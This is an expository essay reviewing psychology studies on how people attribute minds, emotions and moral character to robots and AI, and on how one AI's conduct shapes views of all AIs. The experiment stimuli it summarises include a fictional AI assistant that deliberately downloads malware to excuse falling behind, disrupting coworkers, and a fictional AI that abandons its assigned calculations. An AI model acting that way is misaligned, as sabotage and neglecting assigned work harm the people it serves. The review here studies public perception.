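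People can attribute more emotion to a robot when it is described as having a social use. In the first study in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function* (Wang and Krumhuber, 2018), 151 people in London read short descriptions of four robots. The descriptions differed only in the final sentence, which gave the robots a commercial use, such as guiding shoppers, for one group and a social use, such as keeping lonely people company, for another. A third group read about no use. Participants rated the social robots 25.9 out of 100 for emotion, compared with 13.5 for the commercial robots and 11.6 for those with no stated use. Ratings for thinking were almost the same in all three groups.

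Participants could have reasoned that a companion needs some emotional ability for its job. Wang and Krumhuber weakened this explanation in a second study, with 50 people, by telling participants only that a business or social analysis predicted great economic or social value for the robot. The social robot again scored higher for emotion, at 27.3 compared with 17.1 and 18.8. But "social value" still suggests something about how a robot behaves, particularly since they defined it as support and companionship.

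The results don't fit the dissonance account especially well. If people deny feelings to whatever they exploit, robots built for profit should have scored lower than robots with no stated purpose, but the difference wasn't significant in either study. Wang and Krumhuber suggest that people assume robots serve an economic purpose unless they hear otherwise. The scores were also fairly low to begin with. Perhaps people need to picture serious harm, as in the mine, before they feel a need to justify it.

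Yet picturing harm can also make people see more feeling in a robot. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 429 and 677 people, who read about a scientist and a robot called George. In one version the scientist looks after George's circuits, and in the other he deliberately stabs a scalpel into its sensors. Participants thought George was more capable of feeling pain when the scientist harmed it. The researchers' explanation is that people understand wrongdoing as something one person does to another, so they tend to see a victim when they see someone acting cruelly.

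Reading about the abuse had two opposing effects on how much mind people saw in George. It led them to think George could feel more pain, and people who thought this also saw more mind in it, so the abuse raised its perceived mind indirectly. But among people who gave George the same capacity for pain, those who read about the abuse saw less mind in it. Wieringa and colleagues describe this as anthropomorphizing and dehumanizing the robot at the same time.

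People may have responded differently to George and the miners because of who benefits from the harm. Nobody gains from the scientist's cruelty, so readers can side with the robot without giving anything up, whereas using robots in the mine spares human workers, which gives people a reason to play down the harm. The experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this, including in their questions about the robots' minds. But George was made of the same material whether the scientist repaired it or stabbed it, so a belief that minds need biology can't explain why people changed their view of its pain.

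## Judging all AIs by the conduct of one

People tend to see the members of an outgroup as more alike than the members of their own group, which psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. If people treat humanity as their ingroup, AIs are an outgroup, and people will tend to see them as alike. Someone who thinks all AIs are much the same has a reason to judge every AI by what one does. In two preregistered experiments, *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether people judge AIs this way.

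### An assistant that sabotages its office

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an assistant that does calculations, looks things up and writes summaries at a company. The assistant was an AI chatbot for some participants and a person for others. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its coworkers' work and got many of them scolded. In the neutral version, it followed standard procedure to download software it needed.

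Participants then rated the assistant, and either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general, on scales from 1 to 7. The scales covered negative moral agency (how likely the assistants were to do wrong, such as breaking the law), positive moral agency (how likely they were to do good, such as taking a risk to save someone), and moral patiency (how much they deserved moral concern, such as respectful treatment). Moral agency in this sense is closer to moral character than to the capacity to plan. These ratings measured judgments that often accompany mind attribution, rather than mind attribution itself.

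The second experiment, with 684 people, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal, a name that people in a pilot study had found neither very human nor very machinelike. The groups were now much broader, "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general", and every participant rated both. The table shows how each group's average ratings changed when one of its members did wrong.

| Group | Negative moral agency: neutral, immoral | Moral patiency: neutral, immoral |
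|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74, 3.93 | 3.82, 3.45 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67, 3.49 | 5.89, 5.53 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51, 3.61 | 4.28, 3.65 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05, 4.15 | 6.59, 6.34 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's wrongdoing made people think worse of its whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a human. In the second, it made them think worse of AIs but had no significant effect on their view of humans. Some of the published averages for positive moral agency don't match the statistical tests, but the tests show the same pattern.

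The individual assistants' reputations suffered much more than those of their groups. Ezal's negative moral agency rose by 2.79 points when Ezal was an AI and by 2.88 when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues write that it rose more for the chatbot in the first experiment, but in the published averages it rose more for the human, by 2.63 points compared with 1.90. People therefore don't seem to have condemned a guilty AI more strongly than a guilty human, but they differed in how far they extended the blame to the rest of the group.

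The difference between the two experiments is less clear than the significance tests suggest. In the first, negative moral agency rose by 0.37 points more for chatbots as a group than for human assistants, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.8, so the blame may have spread further among AIs there too. In the second, the assistant had a name, the groups were broader and participants rated both groups. Any of these changes could explain why the blame did not spread to other humans as it had in the first.

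The double standard is also weaker for moral patiency. Ratings of humans in general fell by 0.25 points, which was not significant in the researchers' test. But the test assumed that ratings varied equally in every condition, whereas nearly everyone rated humans close to the maximum and ratings of AIs varied widely. Relative to each group's usual spread of ratings, the fall was about 0.4 standard deviations for both humans and AIs. One person's wrongdoing may therefore have slightly reduced concern for people in general as well. For negative moral agency, ratings rose by about 0.8 standard deviations for AIs and 0.1 for humans, a difference too large to be explained by unequal variation in the ratings.

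Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, participants expected less wrongdoing from AIs than from humans (3.61 compared with 4.15). They judged AIs more harshly only in that one bad act changed their opinion of AIs more than of humans.

People can react similarly to a robot in the same room. In *Scammed By Robots* (Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel, 2025), 48 people bet chocolate coins on the position of a card. One lamp-like robot supposedly shuffled the cards and played against them, while another advised them. The adviser was right nine times, but for half the participants it was wrong in the final double-or-nothing round, and both robots celebrated when those participants lost everything. These participants reported more negative attitudes towards robots in general than those whose adviser was right every time, and the difference was large on two of the three scales (d of about 1).

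In interviews, 16 of the 24 people who got the bad advice said that the robots had deceived them. Nobody in the other group mentioned the robots' intentions. A single wrong answer therefore led many people to attribute intentions, and so agency, to a desk lamp. But the people who got the bad advice had also just lost their winnings, and disappointment alone could have made them think worse of robots. The experiment also had no human advisers, so it can't show that people generalise more readily from robots than from humans.

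### Similar or just unfamiliar

Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are, but did not measure this. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) measured it in *Algorithmic Transference*, a set of 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They first checked that people regard algorithms as outsiders. Participants rated how far human workers and algorithms belonged to their own group on a seven-point scale, giving human workers an average of 5.34 and algorithms 1.86.

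In one study, 502 people read that either an algorithm or a person in Michigan had miscalculated most of the state's unemployment benefits. They then estimated how likely another algorithm or person was to get Arkansas's calculations wrong. The average was 5.44 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.77 for the person (d = 0.55). Participants also rated algorithms doing such work as more alike (5.60) than people doing it (4.46). This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. However, participants rated similarity after making their predictions, so some may have chosen ratings that justified those predictions.

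A second study with 403 people varied perceived similarity directly. Some participants also read that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the expected failure of the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person. This is good evidence that people generalise because they assume algorithms are alike, but it doesn't show that they assume this because algorithms are outsiders. They might assume it because most software they use behaves identically on every computer.

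Unfamiliarity could have the same effect as perceived similarity. Suppose that someone has an estimate of how a group behaves on average, and then sees one member do something surprising. If both their uncertainty and the behaviour of the group's members follow bell curves, the best new estimate moves by:

shift = U / (U + V) × surprise

U is the variance measuring how unsure the person is about the group's average, and V is how much they think members differ from one another. The surprise is the gap between what they expected and what they saw.

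Most people have known hundreds of other humans, so for humans U is small and V is large. With U = 0.05 and V = 1, an act 3 points worse than expected shifts the estimate by only 0.14 points. If someone thinks AIs are very similar (U = 0.05 and V = 0.15), the estimate shifts by 0.75 points. It shifts by almost the same amount if someone thinks AIs differ as much as humans do but knows less about them (U = 0.33 and V = 1). The spread of blame in the second Ezal experiment could therefore occur because people know little about AIs, even if they don't believe AIs are all alike.

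One result counts somewhat against this explanation. Longoni and colleagues gave participants a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those with higher scores generalised just as much. But someone can do well on such a test and still know nothing about the algorithms that states use to calculate benefits. Researchers could test the explanation better by telling participants about wrongdoing by a member of an unfamiliar group of people, such as the staff of a foreign company. If participants blamed the other employees as much as they blame other AIs, there would be less reason to think AIs receive special treatment.

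Longoni and colleagues also found that people stopped generalising to the second algorithm when it would only assist a person who made the final decision. Expected failure dropped from 5.39 to 4.30. The researchers suggest that a team with a human in it no longer looks like an outgroup. Participants may instead have reasoned that a person could catch the algorithm's mistakes, an explanation that doesn't depend on group loyalty.

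### Tight groups and the minds of their members

People may also see less of a mind in someone who seems to be just one part of a group. Psychologists use "entitativity" to mean how much people see a set of individuals as one unit. A marching band has more of it than a crowd waiting for a train. Entitativity differs from outgroup homogeneity because a person's own group can also seem like a single unit.

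In *Lost in the crowd* (2013), Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues tested whether a group's entitativity, or how much it seems like a single unit, affects how much mind people attribute to its members. They mostly used pictures of imaginary sea creatures. In the first of five experiments, 84 commuters in Boston saw a creature alone or with up to four identical companions, and rated how much it seemed to have beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence. They attributed less mind to the creature when it had more companions, but group size accounted for only about 6% of the variation in their ratings.

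The next three experiments always showed five creatures, which rules out the possibility that people paid less attention to each one because there were more to look at. The researchers varied whether the creature resembled the others or was close to them. In the last experiment, 66 students rated three university employees, who wore either matching uniforms or their own clothes. The table compares the average mind ratings, with d calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

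| What made the group tighter | Tighter group | Looser group | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same species (scale 0 to 4) | 1.47 | 1.91 | 0.43 |
| Same colour (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 3.03 | 0.43 |
| Close together (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.32 | 0.32 |
| Uniforms (0 to 100) | 41.1 | 47.8 | 0.68 |

The results point in the same direction across quite different pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole set. But the middle three experiments have another explanation, because the creature in the looser group was always the odd one out. An animal that keeps apart from its companions may look as though it decided to leave them, and people have some reason to see more of a mind in an animal that makes decisions. In the experiment on distance, only the loner's rating rose. The four creatures that stayed together got almost the same rating (3.88) as when all five were together (3.86).

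The experiment on uniforms avoids this problem because nobody stood out, but it measured perceptions of minds less directly, by asking students how well traits such as curious, ambitious and friendly described the employees. Uniforms lowered the ratings of traits that people consider central to human nature. A third group of students saw the employees in their own clothes but read that they wore uniforms at work, and gave them a rating of 46.8.

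Morewedge and colleagues conclude that seeing that people look alike matters more than knowing they belong to a tight group. However, the difference between seeing the uniforms and reading about them was not quite significant (p = .058), and each condition had only about 22 students. If they are right, a row of identical robots should seem to have less mind than one of them alone, even to someone who knows that the single robot came off the same production line.

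In *Threatening Flocks and Mindful Snowflakes*, Fraune, Nishiwaki and colleagues (2017) compared how people responded to single robots, varied groups of robots and uniform, cohesive groups. They ran the study in the United States and Japan because people in more collectivist cultures may respond differently to tight groups, but the results were similar in both countries. Participants viewed the uniform groups more negatively than single robots and found them more threatening than the varied groups. They attributed more mind to the varied groups than to single robots and were more willing to interact with the varied groups.

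These findings only partly agree with those on sea creatures. The clearest difference was that people attributed more mind to varied groups than to single robots, rather than less mind to uniform groups. If belonging to any group hid a robot's mind, varied groups should not have scored higher. Variety may matter more than the number of robots, perhaps because robots that differ from one another look more like individuals. Threat was associated with a lower threshold for seeing a mind in the faces of political opponents, but people did not attribute more mind to the robots they found more threatening.

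Neither study compared an ingroup with an outgroup. The sea creatures and robots belonged to nobody's team, so favouritism can't explain the results. A robot on someone's own team could still seem to have less of a mind if it looked exactly like its teammates.

### Expecting machines to be consistent

*A Small Misstep for Man, a Giant Mistake for AI* (Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson, 2026) explains strong reactions to AI errors without appealing to group feeling. Schulman and colleagues argue that people expect an AI's performance to vary less than a human's, and so treat each new result as better evidence of what the AI is like. For example, a calculator that makes an arithmetic mistake is probably broken, while a person who makes the same mistake may be tired.

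According to the summary in EASP's conference programme, the researchers ran six studies with 2,744 people. In the first two, people expected less variation from AIs than from humans across a range of tasks. In the next three, participants saw an AI's or a human's performance improve or decline by the same amount, and in both cases they changed their impression of the AI more. This pattern doesn't fit simple hostility towards AIs, which would make people quick to notice failures and slow to credit improvements. In the last study, the researchers gave participants the same information about how much the AI's and the human's performance varied, and the difference between AI and human disappeared.

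This strongly supports the variability explanation, because the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the proposed cause. But the studies examine how people update their view of one AI over time, whereas the double standard concerns how people generalize from one AI to others. Someone can believe that each AI behaves consistently but that AIs differ from one another, just as two clocks can each be wrong by a different fixed amount. Schulman and colleagues' account can explain the Ezal results only with the further assumption that AIs resemble one another.

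The account also predicts that one act of sabotage by Ezal would change people's view of the individual AI more than their view of the individual human, because they expect an AI's conduct to vary less, but it did not. Perhaps consistency matters less for deliberate wrongdoing, since one planned act of sabotage is already strong evidence of anyone's character.

Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, found that people did not revise their expectations faster for AI than for humans, even when judging performance. The 900 participants saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and decided after each sequence whether to count on another success. They believed the sequences came from an AI predicting stock prices, a person doing the same, or rolls of dice. Participants counted on another success more often after mostly successful sequences than after mostly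 unsuccessful ones, by 61 percentage points for humans, 56 for AI and 30 for dice.

The gap between humans and AI was not significant in a direct comparison of participants' reactions (p = .19), but it was in a regression (p < .001). The regression probably overstates the certainty because it doesn't account for some people reacting to success more strongly than others. Either way, the AI did not produce the stronger reaction that Schulman and colleagues found. People may expect an AI to be consistent at arithmetic but not at predicting the stock market, where luck matters a great deal.

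### When one system is evidence about another

Whether it is a mistake to judge one AI by another depends on what they share. Let b be the chance that a system fails at some task anyway, and q the chance that it shares whatever made the first system fail. If sharing the cause guarantees a failure, then:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = q + (1 − q)b

Suppose b is 5%. Two chatbots that run copies of the same model with the same instructions share nearly everything, so q might be 0.9, and if one fails, the chance that the other also fails is 90.5%. For systems from different makers, q might be 0.1, which gives 14.5%. That is still almost three times the original 5%, because separate companies may use similar methods and training data. It is therefore reasonable to learn something from another company's failure, but less than from the failure of a copy.

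Even copies can behave differently if their operators give them different instructions or tools. If an office assistant downloads malicious software because someone told it to, its copies elsewhere may be harmless, but that is less certain if it does so because of something it learned in training. Participants in the Ezal experiments read nothing about who had made the assistant or why it wanted an excuse to fall behind, so they had no good way to estimate q. Their average rating of AIs in general moved about 40% as far as their rating of Ezal. This would be too much if most AIs have little in common with Ezal, but about right if many run on the same model.

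People in the benefits study also had to guess how similar the algorithms were. Longoni and colleagues point out that US government agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so a failure in Michigan is limited evidence about Arkansas. Once participants learned this, they generalised no more from algorithms than from people. Their tendency to generalise more from algorithms therefore looks more like a reasonable guess based on poor information than a fixed prejudice, although the message they received went further than the facts by stating that the algorithms were very different.

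People can also generalise too far about a single system. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) describes how people assume that an AI that fails an easy problem will probably fail a harder one, as they do with other people. On the paper's standardized maths questions, a question's difficulty for humans did not predict whether the AI would get it right. A mistake on a simple sum was therefore poor evidence about the AI's ability to do harder ones, though it could be excellent evidence that an identical copy would make the same mistake.

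The same reasoning applies to minds. If two robots have the same hardware and software, good evidence that one can feel pain is good evidence that the other can. But the existence of a copy is no reason to think either robot feels less. Attributing less mind to a robot because it stands among identical ones is therefore a different kind of judgment from expecting its copies to share its faults.

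## Group labels compared with information about the system

If group psychology largely decided which machines people credit with minds, telling people that a robot comes from Germany should change their judgment about as much as telling them that it has moods and feels pain. Someone who believes the description of moods and pain has learned that the robot can feel, whereas its country of origin gives them almost no information about this.

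The table lists the main experiments on groups. Effect sizes are in d unless stated otherwise. "At least" marks a minimum, calculated from the sample as the smallest difference that would have been significant.

| Experiment | What varied | Mind measured? | Direction and size | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackel and colleagues | Arbitrary group of a face | Yes | More mind in ingroup, 0.3 | With real groups, only among strong identifiers |
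| Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt | German or Turkish robot | Yes | More mind in ingroup, at least 0.45 | Same direction in the card game, 0.15 |
| Kuchenbrandt and colleagues | Arbitrary group of a robot | Humanlikeness | Higher for ingroup, at least 0.6 | University labels: no clear effect, then 0.16 |
| Deligianis and colleagues | "Robot" or "computer" group | No | Closer seating, no more trust | Seating result later reversed |
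| Fraune | Robot's team | Yes | No detectable effect, −0.2 to 0.2 | Favouritism recurred in Japan |
| Addison and colleagues | Dark or light robot | No | Slower to spare dark robots, 0.26 | Not with a brown robot added |
| Eyssel and Loughnan | Robot resembling own or other race | Yes | No overall effect, depended on prejudice | Colour hardly affected stereotypes in Banks and Koban |
| Strait and colleagues | Apparent race of androids | No | Dehumanizing comments: 42% and 36%, against 18% | Only one robot per race |
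| De Freitas and colleagues | "Robot" or "human" | Consciousness and soul | Lower for robot, 2.95 | Yes, 2.17 |
| Manoli and colleagues | One AI's wrongdoing | No, moral character | Worse view of all AIs, about 0.8 | Yes, for AIs |
| Morewedge and colleagues | How tight a group looks | Yes | Less mind in tight groups, 0.32 to 0.68 | Partly, with robots |

Seven of the eleven studies measured mind or something close to it. In five of those, a label or colour marked a face or robot as belonging to the participant's own group or a different one. In three of the five, participants attributed more mind to the ingroup, and the other two found no overall difference. The positive results with robots came from small samples and probably overstate the effect, so a typical effect of 0.15 to 0.3 seems more plausible than the two minimums in the table.

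The word "robot" had an effect about ten times as large. If people treat humanity as their group, the word marks an outgroup, but it also identifies the thing in the photograph as a machine. Its effect is therefore poor evidence of what group membership does by itself.

### Describing an AI as sentient or autonomous

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about descriptions. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments in which 2,702 Americans read about an imaginary office assistant called Corion. The first experiment compared an autonomous Corion with one that was not autonomous. The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, then decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The other Corion stayed off until somebody needed it.

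In the second experiment, Corion was either sentient (able to sense and feel) or not. The sentient version took intense pleasure in the breeze and stayed content long afterwards, while the other felt nothing. Participants in both experiments then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100 on six questions about feeling and thinking.

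The sentient Corion scored about 45 points higher than the non-sentient one (d = 2.14), and the autonomous Corion scored about 28 points higher than the non-autonomous one (d = 1.47). A group label with an effect of d = 0.15 to 0.3 would make a difference of about 3 to 6 points, if scores were spread as they were in the sentience experiment.

The comparison favors descriptions over group labels because the descriptions nearly gave participants the answers, which no label experiment did. Participants read that Corion had moods and emotions, and a few minutes later they rated how capable it was of having feelings. A high rating may show only that they understood the story and were willing to go along with it.

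Participants also had only the researchers' word that the AI was sentient, which is different from evidence gathered by watching the AI or studying how it works. Not everyone accepted the claim, even in a story. People who read that Corion was sentient rated its sentience at 69 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Outside an experiment, such a claim may come from a company with something to sell or from a chatbot trained on human writing, and people have good reason to trust either of those less.

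People also inferred qualities that the text left out. In the first experiment, the facts about Corion concerned its independence, yet the autonomous version scored about 30 points higher for sentience. In the second, the sentient version scored about 37 points higher for autonomy. The German students may have similarly inferred good engineering from a German name.

In their third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, Pauketat and colleagues told everyone both whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient, so participants no longer had to infer one from the other. Judging from the test statistics, the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience then shrank from a d of 1.30 to about 0.25, and the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy shrank from 1.64 to about 0.4. If people treat group labels in the same way, a label should lose most of its influence once they have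 direct information about the capacity they are judging.

Sentience still raised overall mind ratings more than autonomy did, with a d of roughly 2.0 compared with 0.7 in the fourth experiment. In the second experiment, sentience had a large effect on perceived mind but raised the two measures of moral consideration by a d of only about 0.25, and one of those increases was not quite significant (p = .054). However, the moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, whereas the mind questions were about Corion, so someone could believe that Corion feels pleasure without changing their view of how people should treat a chatbot that doesn't.

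### Arguments, introductions and behaviour

In Study 4 of *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds like humans do, or that they could not. The arguments came from the philosophical debate over whether the mind consists entirely of physical processes, which a machine might reproduce, or has some non-material part. Participants then wrote about why the arguments they heard were likely to be true.

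People who saw the favourable video gave an average of 6.36 out of 10 when asked whether robots could eventually have conscious minds, and those who saw the unfavourable video gave 3.02 (d of about 1.3). These averages come from separate groups, and nobody answered without seeing a video, so the favourable video may have raised belief, the unfavourable one may have lowered it, or both.

The favourable video also made people more comfortable with robot staff. After seeing a picture of the android Erica, they rated their comfort in a shop with such a robot at 5.11, compared with 3.88 in the other group, and their interest in having one as a companion at 3.50, compared with 1.87. Yet they found their speaker less convincing than the other group found theirs, and felt more strongly that such robots blurred the line between people and machines.

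The writing task makes the result on belief harder to interpret. Someone who has just explained why robots could be conscious may give a high rating to stay consistent, or because they can tell what the researchers want. Believing that some robot could one day have a mind is also different from believing that Erica has one. The study shows that argument can change people's views of what is possible, at least for a few minutes.

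Descriptions can also change how people see a robot without adding new facts. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues, 2020), 77 people online saw a picture of the small humanoid robot NAO with one of two introductions. The researchers wrote both to convey the same facts, but one suggested much more of a mind, and people who read it rated NAO's mind higher (d = 0.76). In a second experiment, 61 people watched videos of NAO doing a puzzle. They attributed more of a mind to it when it waved, nodded, varied its phrases and looked at its partner (d = 0.82).

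Neither effect was clearly present after people met the robot. Wallkötter and colleagues had 99 students in Uppsala read one of the introductions and then play the puzzle with NAO, which behaved in either the sociable or the unsociable way. The table lists these results with the others on descriptions. The d values for Study 4 and the Uppsala meetings were calculated from the published statistics.

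| What people read or saw | What they judged | d |
|---|---|---|
| Corion is sentient, or not | Corion's mind | 2.14 |
| Corion is autonomous, or not | Corion's mind | 1.47 |
| Robots can be conscious, or cannot | Whether robots could have conscious minds | 1.3 |
| Sociable or unsociable NAO, on video | NAO's mind | 0.82 |
| Introduction suggesting more or less mind, online | NAO's mind | 0.76 |
| The same introductions, before meeting NAO | NAO's mind | 0.24, not significant |
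| Sociable or unsociable NAO, in person | NAO's mind | 0.24, not significant |

Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that people who meet a robot have many other cues to draw on, so each one matters less. That is plausible, but the fall from 0.76 to 0.24 was not significant (p = .069), and the online participants may have differed from the students in Uppsala. If the suggestion is right, group labels should also matter less when people meet a robot. Most of the label experiments that found an effect on perceived mind used pictures, and the card game, in which people sat with two real robots, found only a very small effect.

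Contact can also make people fonder of a robot without reliably changing how much mind they see in it. In two experiments, researchers in Turkey had people and a humanoid robot called Doğa take turns asking each other increasingly personal questions. A hidden experimenter operated the robot, which gave scripted answers. In the first experiment, with 103 students, those who talked to Doğa felt warmer towards social robots than those who had not met it, and rated robots higher on capacities such as thought and pain. In the second, with 148 people from the wider community, talking to Doğa also increased trust and sympathy, but neither ratings of robots' minds nor overall attitudes rose significantly. Even among the students, sympathy, respect and other positive emotions accounted for the warmer attitudes, while the change in perceived mind did not.

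Descriptions of a robot's mind have changed mind ratings several times as much as group labels have. This ratio is rough because the figures come from different scales, robots and samples. An experiment could compare the two effects directly by telling each participant whether a robot comes from their own country or another one, and what it can or cannot feel. It would also show whether the label still matters once people have read the description.

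### When a label can make a difference

The threshold curve for doll faces suggests when it should. A label moves the threshold, T, but leaves the other evidence, x, as it was. The effect is easiest to see in terms of odds, the chance that someone sees a mind divided by the chance that they don't:

P / (1 − P) = exp(k(x − T))

Lowering the threshold T from 67 to 63, the difference Hackel and colleagues found, multiplies the odds by exp(4k). With the same illustrative slope as before (k = 0.2), the odds rise by a factor of about 2.2 whatever the starting odds, but the change in percentage points varies widely with the strength of the other evidence.

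| Chance of seeing a mind, outgroup label | Chance with an ingroup label | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 |
| 30% | 49% | 19 |
| 60% | 77% | 17 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Most people are nearly certain that today's machines feel nothing, so on this model an ingroup label can hardly change their view of a robot's experience. They are less sure about agency, so a label can change that judgment more. If machines became so lifelike that people were unsure about their feelings too, labels would matter more, even if people's ingroup bias stayed the same.

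The experiments with robots give this model only weak support. In Fraune's noise game, a robot's team made no detectable difference, even though the ratings left plenty of room for one. In the French experiment, the country label did not affect the most ambiguous robot. The curve describes how people sort pictures between a doll and a person. A robot with a German flag may be ambiguous in a different way, because people know it is a robot and are unsure only about what robots can do.

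### False minds and missed minds

An ingroup label makes people more inclined to see a mind in a machine, which is a mistake if the machine has none but correct if it has one. An outgroup label does the reverse. Calling something a robot, placing it among identical copies and regarding silicon as a lesser material also make people more likely to miss a mind that is there. Racial prejudice seems to make people see less of a mind in a robot coloured like an outgroup than in one coloured like their own group.

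None of the experiments can show which participants judged the robots' minds correctly. If no robot in 2012 felt anything, the students who saw less of a mind in Arman, the robot with a Turkish name, were closer to the truth than those who judged Armin, the one with a German name, even though a name is a bad reason to judge a robot's mind differently.

The effect of threat is less clear. Partisans who felt threatened by the other party saw a mind in its members' faces even when the faces looked less human. This doesn't establish whether they saw more agency, more experience or both, because the two rise together as a face becomes more human. With machines, perceptions of agency and experience could diverge. A rival is dangerous because it can plan and act, so someone who feels threatened has a reason to look for signs of agency. They have no similar reason to look for signs of hunger or pain,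 and some reason to overlook them, because it is harder to fight or switch off something that suffers.

Pauketat and colleagues provide related evidence on how an AI's apparent agency affects the threat people see in it. Describing an AI called Corion as autonomous made people think AI more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, with a d between about 0.1 and 0.3. Describing it as sentient did so in only one of the three that varied sentience. Participants in that experiment, the second, were told nothing about Corion's autonomy and inferred a good deal of it, which Pauketat and colleagues think may explain the result. To test the reverse, whether threat changes how people perceive an AI's mind, researchers could tell some participants that an AI is competing for their jobs and then ask separately what it can plan and what it can feel.

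### Chatbots on one's own side

People may think of a chatbot as politically on their side, even though it has no flag or skin tone. Wingen and colleagues (2026) report four studies of this with 1,752 people in the United States and Germany, in a summary in EASP's conference programme. In the first, people trusted a chatbot more if they thought its politics were close to their own. In the second, the researchers varied the chatbot's supposed ideology, and a match with the participant's own increased trust. The other two studies varied perceived similarity directly, with the same result.

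*When AI is (not) in your camp* appears to report an expanded version of this research, with 3,293 people in five preregistered studies. It adds a task with real donations. In an exploratory analysis of that task, a chatbot's recommendations influenced people who did not already know the charity.

These results show that labels can affect how people respond to chatbots, but trusting a chatbot is different from attributing a mind to it. A conservative could reasonably expect a liberal chatbot to slant its answers without having any view on whether it thinks or feels. The same person might trust a conservative newspaper for the same reason.

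Agreeing with a chatbot has a similar effect, even without a party label. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people talk with a version of GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as whether space exploration is worth the money. The researchers told the model which side to take and whether to sound extroverted or introverted. People found a chatbot that shared their opinion more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive than one that didn't. Sharing a personality made little difference, and introverts gave the introverted version lower ratings for trust and competence.

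A shared personality did not help the chatbot as shared views did, which suggests that not every similarity makes people treat a chatbot as one of their group. The results better fit a simpler explanation, which is that people think well of someone who argues for what they already believe. Ratings of warmth are closer to judgments about mind than ratings of trust are, but people also call letters and voices warm, so these ratings don't show that people think the chatbot has a mind. Researchers could test whether political labels affect mind attribution by introducing the same chatbot as liberal or conservative and asking people whether it can plan, want things or suffer. The chatbot's answers would have to be identical under both labels, because arguing well for one side also gives people evidence of its abilities.

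Behaviour seems to affect how much mind people see in a chatbot. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacobs and others in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing its responses to three short prompts. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes another experiment, in which people chatted for eight minutes with a warm, empathetic chatbot, a factual one or one with default settings. The warm version scored higher on almost all the measures, which included mind attribution. People in both experiments saw what the system did, which is better evidence than a label, though an operator can produce a warm style with a sentence of instructions.

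### What researchers and the public believe about AI experience

If information about AI systems determined whether people attribute minds to them, people who know a lot about AI should hold different views from people who know little. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, before much more capable systems were released. They defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel from a single point of view, and asked how likely it was that an AI system would have it by certain dates. The table gives the median answers.

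| Date | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Researchers' and the public's forecasts did not differ significantly overall, though researchers gave a lower median chance that AI would never have experience (10%, compared with the public's 25%). Technical knowledge may therefore do little to settle the question, perhaps because people disagree about consciousness and not about how the systems work. Answers also varied widely. The public's average for 2024 was 16%, more than three times the median, so a minority must have given quite high figures.

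Knowledge seems to matter more for what people take as a sign of experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. No more than half of the researchers thought this about any ability on the list. People who hold the public's view will see evidence of a mind each time a system masters another of these tasks, but most of the researchers would not. Neither group was confident that we could recognise experience if it arose, with a median estimate of 60% in both.

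Under the threshold model, labels can sway a population that gives a probability of 30% or 60% much more than one that gives 5%. Survey respondents judged whether any AI system would have experience, not whether a particular one did, so their figures can't be used directly in the equation. But if people do become less certain over the next decade, group loyalties could influence their beliefs more.

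*AI Consciousness Will Divide Society* argues that people will not agree on whether AI is conscious, because nobody can measure consciousness directly, economic and political incentives conflict, and AI systems' behaviour can suggest something quite different from how they work inside. It warns that the disagreement could become politically polarised. The earlier essay that it revises, *AI rights will divide us*, describes how that might begin, with some people growing attached to humanlike AIs and demanding rights for them, while others find those rights too costly or too risky.

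Undark's *A Culture War is Brewing Over Moral Concern for AI* (2025) predicts that opinion will split along existing ideological lines, whether or not any AI is conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch also fears a division into two camps, as Hohmann reports in *Sentient AI*.

These are forecasts, and the survey data don't yet support the forecast of a partisan split. Dreksler and colleagues found considerable disagreement within both of their samples, but people can disagree about a question for decades without dividing along party lines. To tell whether they have started to, researchers would have to ask the same questions every year and check how well a person's party predicts the answers.

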